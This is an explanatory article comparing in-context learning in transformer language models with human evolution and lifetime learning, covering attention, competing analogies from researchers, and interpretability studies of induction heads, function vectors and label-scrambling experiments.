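# In-context learning in transformers compared with learning in a human lifetime

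## What is learning in context, and what does it have to do with a human lifetime?

In-context learning is a change in what a language model can or will do that comes from the text it is working on, while the numbers that make up the model stay the same. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this with a word puzzle in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of common English words, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to give back the original word. It solved about 8% of the puzzles with no worked example, 45% with one example, and about 67% with a hundred. The examples were solved puzzles placed in the text before the new one, and nobody retrained the model between trials.

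If a person improved like this over a hundred puzzles, we would say that they had learned. Whether that word fits the model equally well is part of a larger question about how models compare with people. Some researchers liken all of a model's training to biological evolution, and what it then picks up from its context to what a person learns in a lifetime. Judging that comparison requires some knowledge of how such a model works and how it is trained.

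### How a transformer works

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through 96 layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. The network's 175 billion weights are adjustable numbers that determine how the layers transform the lists.

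Attention is the step within a layer that lets one token draw on others. Zhao (2026) explains it as a kind of memory lookup in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Each token produces a request (its query), an address (its key) and stored content (its value). The layer compares the current token's request with the addresses of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the contents in those proportions. If v_j is the content at position j and a_tj is its share for token t, then token t receives the sum of a_tj · v_j over all positions j up to t. A mask blocks later positions.

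A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stores the addresses and contents of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and attention reads from this cache when the network processes each later token.

The context window is the amount of text, including the model's own earlier output, that the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, which dates from September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, GPT-3's window held about five pages, so few that a comparison with a lifetime of learning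 would have seemed odd, while the newer model's holds about 2,500.

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developers run the network over an enormous body of text and score how well it predicts each next token. Writing θ for all the weights together and z for the tokens, the error on a passage is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(z_{t+1} | z_1, …, z_t),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves the weight a small step that way: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens of this. In post-training, developers change the weights further, using model answers, human ratings and rewards for success, until the text predictor behaves as an assistant. After that the weights ordinarily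 stay fixed. During use only the activations change, that is, the intermediate results that the network computes from the text at hand.

### Two places to store a lesson

A transformer can learn in two ways. In-weight learning changes the weights during training, while in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and exists only in the activations. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, a paper that compares transformers with evolving organisms, describes in-weight learning as permanent and in-context learning as ephemeral. Deleting the context distinguishes the two, because it removes abilities that came from the context but leaves those in the weights, which are available in every new conversation.

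Zhao writes in-context learning as ŷ = T_θ(C, x), where C is a set of examples, x is a new item, ŷ is the model's answer, and T_θ is the network with its weights θ held constant. Zhao argues that the context can pose a learning problem, in which the network has to infer the hidden rule behind the examples and apply it to x. This inference distinguishes in-context learning from the way any model's output changes with its input.

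*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning as any case in which earlier text helps a model predict later text. The best predictor with access to what came before must do better than the best predictor that sees only the present item and its position. Worked examples can meet this condition, but so can an instruction, a sentence that casts the model as an expert translator, or an explanation attached to an answer. Even a list of unsolved problems can improve performance, probably because it leads the model to use a skill it already has. The definition also covers a network that stores one item and reproduces it after a delay. A demonstration of in-context learning in this broad sense may therefore show little more than the ability to remember a phone number, which matters when comparing models with human beings.

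Learning from documents is a more demanding test. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts whose contents models were unlikely to know from training, including the case law of an invented country, the rules of new games and the manuals of new products. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of the time averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, reached 23.7%. Stronger models have since replaced all ten, so the low scores reflect the models available around the start of 2026. The rise from almost nothing is what bears on the definition, because the documents must have supplied most of what the models needed.

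Transformers can also learn in context from feedback. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers that learn from reward within a task through their activations, with no update to the weights. A model can even supply its own material. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning as a form of in-context learning, and notes that a phrase as short as "Let's think step by step" can be enough. This works because the context window includes the model's own output, so later forward passes can use each step the model has written.

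### The outer loop and the inner loop

Brown and colleagues used two loops to explain why a network trained only to predict text can also learn from the text it is given. In the outer loop, pretraining, gradient descent slowly builds a wide range of skills and pattern-recognition abilities into the weights. In the inner loop, which runs within a single context, the model uses those abilities to adapt quickly to the current task. Ordinary documents often repeat the same small task, as in a list of sums or a column of translated words. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few entries will predict the rest better, so gradient descent strengthens its ability to learn from context.

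The whole arrangement is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. A slow process that works across many tasks produces a learner that can deal quickly with a new one. Brown and colleagues use "in-context learning" for the inner loop alone. Researchers had built meta-learning systems on purpose before GPT-3. *From Memories to Maps* describes work from 2016 that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the outer loop for a recurrent network, which came to carry out its own reinforcement-learning strategy in its activations.

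The two loops need not resemble each other. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) stresses that the inner procedure can have a different learning rate, update rule and built-in biases from the outer one. So the slowness of gradient descent doesn't mean that the learner it produces must be slow. But the outer loop still affects how the inner one learns. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two families of mathematical functions under different training schedules, then switched from one family to the other in the middle of a context. The schedule affected how well a model recovered from the earlier, now misleading examples.

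Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" to cover both a model that works out a new task from scratch and one that recognises a task it met in training, with many cases in between. Translation has to come largely from training, since a handful of sentence pairs can't contain a whole language. The letter puzzles look more like new learning, because they are artificial and GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples. So does its use of invented words. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which misspells the verb but uses it in roughly the right sense. Examples could not teach the model every rule, however. On a task with words spelled backwards, it still scored under 1% after a hundred demonstrations, while a child grasps the task from one. What a model can learn in context depends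 on what training has prepared it to learn, and Brown and colleagues remark that it is unclear how much even people learn from scratch.

### The human side of the comparison

Humans adapt on more than two timescales. Evolution changes the genome over many generations, through selection among individuals who differ. Development then builds each individual's brain, guided by genes and shaped by experience from early on. Long-term learning changes the synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and can last for decades. Short-term memory holds a little information for seconds or minutes, largely in the ongoing activity of nerve cells.

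Within a lifetime, people sometimes infer a rule almost at once and at other times improve gradually by trial and error. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares these two ways of learning to in-context and in-weight learning in transformers. On this comparison, both kinds of transformer learning have counterparts within a single human life.

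The transformer has two loops to match with at least four human processes, and the two-loop account does not settle which corresponds to which. In *AutoHebb* (2026), for example, the inner loop strengthens and weakens connections as the network runs, much as synapses change, and the outer loop can be an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent. The paper describes the structure that the outer loop supplies as either innate or acquired earlier in life, and the same mathematics fits both readings.

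In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman chooses the first reading. Under his evolution mapping, training a model's weights corresponds to evolution, and what the model learns from its context corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than any fluent speaker ever meets, and teaching a trained network a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset where a person may need only an explanation. These differences count against gradient descent as a model of human learning, but they look much less strange if it corresponds to the long history of a species. Buckman acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since language models already have more parameters than would match the size of human DNA, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. Rival mappings compare weight training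 to a lifetime, or place both kinds of learning somewhere between the human timescales.

### What depends on the answer

The comparison matters partly for forecasting what models will be able to do. If context does for a model what a lifetime does for a person, then a model with fixed weights might in time learn a profession on the job, given a long enough window and a good enough inner learner. If context is closer to short-term memory, models lack something that larger windows will not supply. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, leans towards the second description. It notes that current systems have no way to transfer what they learn in context to their weights, and compares losing everything learned in a conversation when it ends to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. The discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*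 raises a stronger doubt about whether activations alone could ever sustain open-ended learning while the weights stay frozen.

Some researchers do let a model's weights change during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes such a system and likens the changing weights to long-term memory and the attention window to short-term memory. The analogy is natural for a system that has both, and it gives context a much smaller role than Buckman does.

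Recent results are nevertheless more favourable to learners with fixed weights. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game repeatedly and keep notes, which are returned to them as context. In July 2026, practice brought no measurable benefit. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. The models' weights did not change between playthroughs. But the improvement from July to October came with new models, so better training seems to have produced better learning in context. Ten playthroughs are also far less experience than a person gains over a career.

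The comparison also affects where to look for a model's values. People inherit hunger, fear and attachment to their kin, but they acquire political causes and loyalties to particular friends during their lives. If weight training is like evolution, a newly trained model may have only the rough equivalent of innate drives, and the values that matter could form later, over a long context. An evaluator who questions the model with a short prompt would then be examining something like an infant. If weight training is more like a lifetime, the values are already in the weights, and a short prompt is more likely to reveal them.

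In an older argument about AI risk, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that selection for reproduction produced human minds that pursue goals of their own, and that training might do something similar. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argues that deep learning lacks the properties that led natural selection to create such an inner optimiser. On that view, the values a language model displays are likely to remain fairly safe and steerable. This dispute is about what training puts into the weights. The evolution mapping raises a second worry, about the context, because a person's goals also depend on what happens after birth, and a model's context is written partly by its users and partly by the model itself.

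## Which human process does weight training resemble, and which does in-context learning?

Researchers have proposed three answers. Their proponents largely agree about how models work but disagree about humans, mainly about how much of an adult's knowledge comes from the genome.

### Weight training as evolution

Buckman arrived at the comparison between weight training and evolution from a list of ways in which neural networks seem to learn worse than people. Networks need more data, and they have separate phases for training and use, while people learn all the time. A network trained on a new skill can also suddenly become much worse at an old one (catastrophic forgetting), whereas a person's skills fade slowly. Buckman thinks the wrong things are being compared, both by those who take these differences as proof that deep learning can't reach human-level intelligence and by those who look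 to the brain for ways to fix them.

His mapping accounts for these two features as well as for the data. Human intelligence does have two phases if evolution counts as the first. Evolution compresses the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, and then one brain learns from one life. There is also a parallel to forgetting, because a lineage can lose abilities as it evolves. One reader of the essay noted that ours lost the ability to breathe under water after the fish Tiktaalik left the sea.

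Buckman also points to a mathematical link, which Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (2026), derives in detail. Suppose that organisms reproduce asexually, that a list of numbers ϕ describes each genotype, and that generation g clusters around an average ϕ_g with variance σ_g². Selection multiplies the share of each genotype by its fitness F(ϕ), and mutation then blurs the result. As long as the spread is small, the average moves like this:

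ϕ_{g+1} = ϕ_g + σ_g² ∇log F(ϕ_g)

This equation has the same form as the gradient-descent rule for training a network. Fitness replaces error, so the minus sign becomes a plus, and the population's variance replaces the step size η. A population with no variation doesn't change, because selection has no differences to act on.

The equation supports the evolution mapping less than it seems to. In Grimmer's model, the genotype sets a network's starting weights and learning rule, and the network then trains by its own gradient steps within a lifetime. Gradient steps therefore occur in both the evolutionary loop and the lifetime loop, so finding them in weight training doesn't show which loop it belongs to. Grimmer counts an ordinary training run as a lifetime, but one with an evolutionary amount of data. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, a line of human ancestors would have taken in about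 730 billion words, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. However, a network gets an error signal on every token, while the ancestors' words could affect the genome only through who survived and had children.

A table in *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the evolution mapping. It matches a model's weights to DNA and its internal record of the conversation so far to human knowledge. Supporters of this mapping would have to say that ChatGPT knows Lincoln was a US president only in the way a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven, and that the only things it knows in the way people know about Lincoln are those a user has told it. This is an odd description of ChatGPT, because it can explain Lincoln's presidency to anyone who asks.

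The post relied on the linguist Noam Chomsky's hypothesis that children must bring much innate structure to language, because they learn it from so little speech. The post's author later withdrew most of the argument. One reason was that children also see, touch and act in the world that the words describe, so a word count leaves out much of the data they learn from.

### Weight training as a lifetime of learning

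Steven Byrnes proposed a different set of correspondences in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Using an agent that plays Pac-Man as an example, he compares the genome to the source code that trains and runs the agent, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent's behaviour. Evolution has no counterpart in the program, since engineers wrote the code.

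Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the view of the brain behind this comparison. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which starts out much like a network with random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering part, which supplies goals and rewards. If weight training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, innate drives correspond most closely to the training objective and reward signals that developers choose. The weights store what the model learns from that objective and those signals.

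The main evidence for this mapping is the small size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neocortex alone has more than 100 trillion synapses. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full list of the cortex's connections would take at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome of up to 200 million bits, and the wiring of its 302 neurons fits into about 90,000. Because the human genome can't list the brain's connections, it has to contain rules for growing the brain.

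A commenter under the LessWrong post concluded that about 99.9% of what people know, meaning the strengths of their synapses, comes from their own experience. Language models have no comparable limit on how much training can set directly. Gradient descent sets every one of GPT-3's weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The commenter added that context is tiny by comparison. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a window of a million tokens holds roughly two megabytes of text. For a model of GPT-3's size with such a window, the weights would take up more than 100,000 times as much space as the text. In people, by contrast, a lifetime can add far more information than the genome supplied. The commenter compared context to short-term memory, and on these numbers it looks more like that than like a lifetime.

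Two points weaken the argument from size. Byrnes added a correction to his essay saying that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks that almost all human knowledge must be learned during life, even on very conservative assumptions. The LessWrong author replied to the commenter that a short program can expand into a very long list of machine instructions, so a few megabytes of well-compressed code might specify a great deal of human ability.

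Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability remains after such compression. They trained a network of about 2,000 weights, which represented the genome, to generate the roughly 600,000 weights of a second network that recognises handwritten digits. The generated digit recogniser scored 94% before any training, against about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, it still scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged, not just their typical sizes.

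Digit recognition is a simple task, and the inherited weights did not help the network learn to classify clothes. On harder problems, though, Shuvaev and colleagues found that compression did help networks adapt to new tasks. They suggest that a narrow bottleneck may force evolution to keep simple, reusable circuits. The bottleneck thus leaves room for a good deal of innate skill, but not for the large stock of arbitrary facts that language models carry, such as who was president in 1863.

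Byrnes also argues that a brain that inherits almost no knowledge has to be good at learning, whereas a network that has already learned the contents of a textbook gains little from reading it. The pressure to learn in context during pretraining must therefore come from elsewhere, such as patterns that recur within documents. Byrnes knew of no animal that starts life with a large body of knowledge and then extends it indefinitely, and a language model would have to do both for the evolution mapping to work. He thought that GPT-3 could do some of this, but that its finite context window alone would stop it from extending its knowledge indefinitely. Context windows have since grown almost five-hundredfold, but they are still finite.

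Comparing weight training to lifetime learning also has a weakness. A person keeps learning while solving a problem, using the same mechanisms as when studying. Byrnes compares a mind without this constant updating to an amnesiac's. A deployed model's weights no longer change, so if training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, that learning ends before anyone uses the model.

### Does evolution supply knowledge or a way to learn?

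Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, debated this point with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" because, like evolution, it provides a starting point that already has a lot of knowledge and intelligence, which reinforcement learning can build on. But he said the two work differently. Developers train models to imitate internet documents because nobody knows how to run evolution, and in his view the results are more like ghosts than animals.

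Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge during life and doesn't really provide the knowledge itself. The weights of a trained model are already a kind of brain, whereas a sperm and an egg contain no brain and too little DNA to describe every synapse of one. Karpathy agreed that the genome must work by drastic compression and encode learning algorithms.

Karpathy replied that during pretraining the network picks up facts and, separately, becomes intelligent, because patterns in the data lead it to form internal circuits for tasks such as learning in context. He suspects that the facts do harm, since models rely on them too much and cope badly with anything unlike the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms for solving problems, which he calls the cognitive core.

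If Karpathy is right, each of the two mappings describes part of what the weights contain. They hold learning algorithms like those a genome could pass on, and facts like those a person learns at school. Patel's distinction is also less clear in animals than he made it sound. Karpathy gave the example of the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth and so must inherit a working skill as well as the ability to learn new ones.

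Patel then compared how much a model stores per token in training and in context. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a token in context, its key-value cache grows by 320 kilobytes, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that the contrast matters, and compared the cache to working memory. But the cache can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does, which is at most about 17 bits per token, so by this measure the gap is a few hundredfold. Context does preserve what the model reads far more faithfully than training does, but the 320 kilobytes mostly reflect the format in which the network stores it.

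### Between the human timescales

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed both weight training and in-context learning between human processes in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He started from the same gap in data as Buckman. Models need trillions of tokens of training, but trained models are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens. Amodei explained the gap by saying that models start from random weights, while a human brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. On his account, training therefore has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn while growing up.

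He described human adaptation as a spectrum that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and on-the-spot human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning. In his view, models learn at different points on this spectrum than people do, and some human ways of learning have no exact counterpart in models.

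The storage figures fit this quite well. GPT-3's weights amount to about 3 × 10^12 bits, roughly midway between the human genome and the wiring of the cortex on a logarithmic scale. The cortex figure is too uncertain for the exact position to mean much, but the weights are clearly larger than the genome and probably smaller than the cortex's wiring.

A model's abilities at the start of a session are harder to match to a human counterpart. Buckman suggested that they exceed a baby's because the weights may hold more information than DNA does. A reader of his essay replied that the number of weights overstates this information, because networks use dense layers for ease of computation and the part that matters is probably much smaller. Even if so, the model would fit in a smaller file but be no more like a newborn.

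Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that pretraining has any human counterpart. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he said that it resembles both childhood and evolution and is meant to fill the role of both, but that the differences are large. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, yet understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Evolution may also supply something that text does not. Sutskever described a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. He was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a sign that built-in emotions help people judge how well they are doing, and was unsure whether a model could get the same from pretraining.

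The table sets out how each mapping handles the main features of the two kinds of learning, including those that fit it badly.

| | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping | Intermediate mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of weight training | Evolution | A lifetime of learning | Something between evolution and on-the-spot learning |
| Counterpart of in-context learning | A lifetime of learning | Short-term memory | Something between long-term and short-term learning |
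| What each store holds | Weights hold innate abilities and context holds knowledge; the facts in the weights fit badly | Weights hold knowledge and skills, and context holds the matter at hand | Weights hold both knowledge and ways of learning |
| Speed | Slow training and fast learning in context both fit | Training needs far more text than a person does | Training needs more text than a life, and less time than evolution |
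| Persistence | The end of a session is like death | The end of a session is like forgetting; frozen weights fit badly | Context outlasts human short-term memory but not long-term memory |
| Starting point | A new session is like a newborn, but far more capable | Random weights are like a newborn, but with less structure | Training starts below a newborn and a session starts far above one |
| Size of the channel | Weights are too large for a genome, and context is too small for a life | Large weights and a small context both fit | Weights lie between genome and cortex |

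### Which observations would favour each answer?

Two familiar facts do little to settle whether weight training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime. A model loses everything in its context when a session ends, which looks like short-term forgetting but also fits the evolution mapping. As Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, evolution passes on only what is in the genome, so what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. The huge quantity of training text could likewise mean that training resembles evolution or that it resembles a very inefficient childhood.

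The strongest evidence that weight training resembles evolution would be models with fixed weights that learn new concepts and skills from context alone and keep improving as their experience grows. The comparison would also be stronger if developers could remove facts from a network without damaging its ability to learn, as Karpathy hopes. Patel asked Amodei why companies build training environments to teach models particular programs, such as Slack, if models learn so well from context. Amodei answered that the aim, as with pretraining, is broad generalisation rather than a list of skills. If companies found that they could drop such training because models learned each new tool while using it, that would support Buckman's view.

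If weight training resembles learning over a human lifetime, context would mostly help a model recall and recombine what it had already learned in training. Context would also overload easily, and lasting expertise would require changes to the weights. Gradual weight training would show patterns familiar from human long-term learning, and a model's preferences would mostly stay the same from one context to the next.

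The intermediate mapping is the hardest to test because almost any result can be made to fit a middle position. To be testable, it has to predict that models learn more from context than people can hold in short-term memory, such as an entire long manual, but less than an apprentice learns in a year. It would be weakened if the facts in the weights acted like schooling and the learning algorithms acted like inheritance. Weight training would then have no single place on Amodei's spectrum, and Sutskever's doubt that it has a human counterpart would fit better.

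## What happens inside a transformer when it learns from its context?

Brown and colleagues noted that when a model makes good use of examples, it may be recognising a task from its training or working out a new one. Models must work out new tasks for the evolution mapping to hold, whereas under the lifetime mapping we would expect them mostly to recognise old ones.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these abilities task recognition and task learning. A model that only recognises a task uses the example questions and the range of possible answers, but not which answer belongs to which question, so scrambling the answers should not affect its performance. Researchers have used this test, and have also looked for the parts of the network responsible for these abilities.

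### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token.

For example, a transformer might read the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", with each word as one token. In an early layer, one head copies into each token some information about the token before it, so the numbers for "Dursley" now also record that "Mrs" came just before. When the network processes the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer searches for a token with this record. It finds "Dursley", copies its content forward and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs"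 have no information in common at the start, so the induction head can't match them until the earlier head has copied information about the first "Mrs" into "Dursley".

The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. The model applies a procedure stored in its weights to content it finds in the context. This is a simple kind of learning, and it resembles the way people recalling a list tend to go from one item to the one that followed it.

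Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of prediction error based on the natural logarithm). At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

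One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such jump. They did when the researchers changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, though, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence, and they warned that some other change at the same point in training might explain both the induction heads and the jump.

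### Function vectors

A model that has seen "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" produces "Cairo", which it can't have copied because the word isn't in the text. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a compact internal signal that represents the task in cases like this.

They worked with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 448 attention heads. They ran it on many lists of words paired with their opposites and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the lists, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. If this made the correct answer more likely, that head must have carried information about the task. The sum of the average outputs of the ten most influential heads is the function vector for opposites.

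Todd and colleagues added such vectors to an early-middle layer while the model processed a single word with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they show how much of the examples' effect the vector can reproduce. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

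Adding the vector in the last layers had much less effect. This suggests that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than containing the answers. On this evidence, the examples select an ability already in the weights.

### Which heads matter more?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They removed selected heads by replacing their output with an average, then measured how well the models learned from ten examples. Removing function-vector heads impaired this learning much more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Some heads behave partly in both ways. When the researchers kept the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more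 than a billion weights did little more harm than removing heads at random.

The conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises largely because the two teams measured different things. Induction heads affected how much better models predicted the 500th token than the 50th, while function-vector heads affected accuracy on tasks. Later tokens are easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur, and models can predict those by copying alone.

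Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. They conjectured that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a one-billion-weight model that gained nothing from copying. Its training error excluded every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The model became 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained one. But on 34 tasks that require a model to produce its own answer, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers made sure that no example contained the answer, it scored 22.1% against 15.1%. The experiment shows that a model can learn such tasks without the abrupt rise of copying,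 but not that it can learn them without any copying, since this one still had some weak induction heads.

Induction heads remain important when the pattern is new. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-weight model became much worse. By contrast, models largely know from training how to name capitals, give opposites and translate words. Both sets of results make sense if function-vector heads mostly signal which known task to perform and induction heads use information found only in the context. The models in these comparisons are small by current standards, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head may differ in the largest models.

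### Context as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe in-context learning at a more abstract level. In their account, a model learns in training that each document follows some hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography. When it reads a prompt, it behaves as if it were working out which concept produced the text. Its prediction is an average over the candidates, weighted by how probable the prompt has made each one:

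p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum becomes an integral if the concepts form a continuum.

Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, "give the person's nationality" and "give the person's occupation", and the model initially assigns them equal probability. Suppose also that the next word is a nationality with probability 0.8 under the nationality task and 0.2 under the occupation task. The second probability isn't zero because a biography may call someone "a German physicist". The prompt gives three examples: Einstein was German, Gandhi was Indian, Picasso was Spanish. Each is four times as likely under the nationality task, so each multiplies the odds of that task by four.

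| Examples read | Odds for the nationality task | Belief in it | Chance that a nationality comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Einstein | 4 to 1 | 80% | 68% |
| Einstein, Gandhi | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Einstein, Gandhi, Picasso | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 79.1% |

If the third example had been "Picasso was a painter", the odds would have fallen back to 4 to 1. The examples make a nationality a likely continuation of "Marie Curie was", but the fact that she was Polish has to come from the weights.

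Xie and colleagues assume that the task in the prompt is among the concepts behind the training data. A task with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the examples show, so with a fixed list of tasks, the account covers only recognition of tasks already on it. But a candidate can also be a family of rules. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) consider families such as all straight-line functions, y = wx + b. They prove that uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, much as the odds above grow by a constant factor. An ideal predictor's remaining error then depends on how hard it is to determine the particular function, here the values of w and b. Those values may never have appeared in training, so Bayesian updating can include learning a new rule if training has prepared the model for that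 family.

The account describes what the predictions should be but not which operations produce them. One proposal is that the forward pass performs something like gradient descent on the examples.

### What scrambled labels show

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Performance usually dropped by no more than five percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences generally lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. The models seemed to learn from the examples what kind of text and answers to expect, and to rely on their training for the rest.

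Later experiments showed that recognition was only part of the explanation. Pan and colleagues compared random answers with consistent but arbitrary ones, such as numbers in place of "positive" and "negative". When the answers were random, the model could only recognize the task, and performance hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Performance rose with both when the answers were arbitrary but consistent. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary answers as with normal ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model might be linking each number to a category it already knows, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

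Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, asked models to tell which of two of the paper's authors wrote each of their private messages to each other, a task no model could already know. All but one of the models did better than chance. They may have had a general idea of how to identify an author, but they could only learn these two people's styles from the context. Kossen and colleagues also explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random answers in the examples. Random answers do more harm when there are more examples and in larger models, and they reduce a model's confidence before they change its answers.

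Reversing the labels in the examples tests whether a model follows its context or its training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped "positive" and "negative" in every example but scored the answers by their true meaning. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it mostly followed the examples. Smaller models kept to the usual meanings. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of it trained further to follow instructions never scored below chance. That training had made the models rely more on the ordinary meaning of the labels.

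Whether a model can learn reversed labels from its context depends on more than its size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the view that small models can't, but in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) every model, including two with little more than a billion weights, learned reversed labels on one group of tasks.

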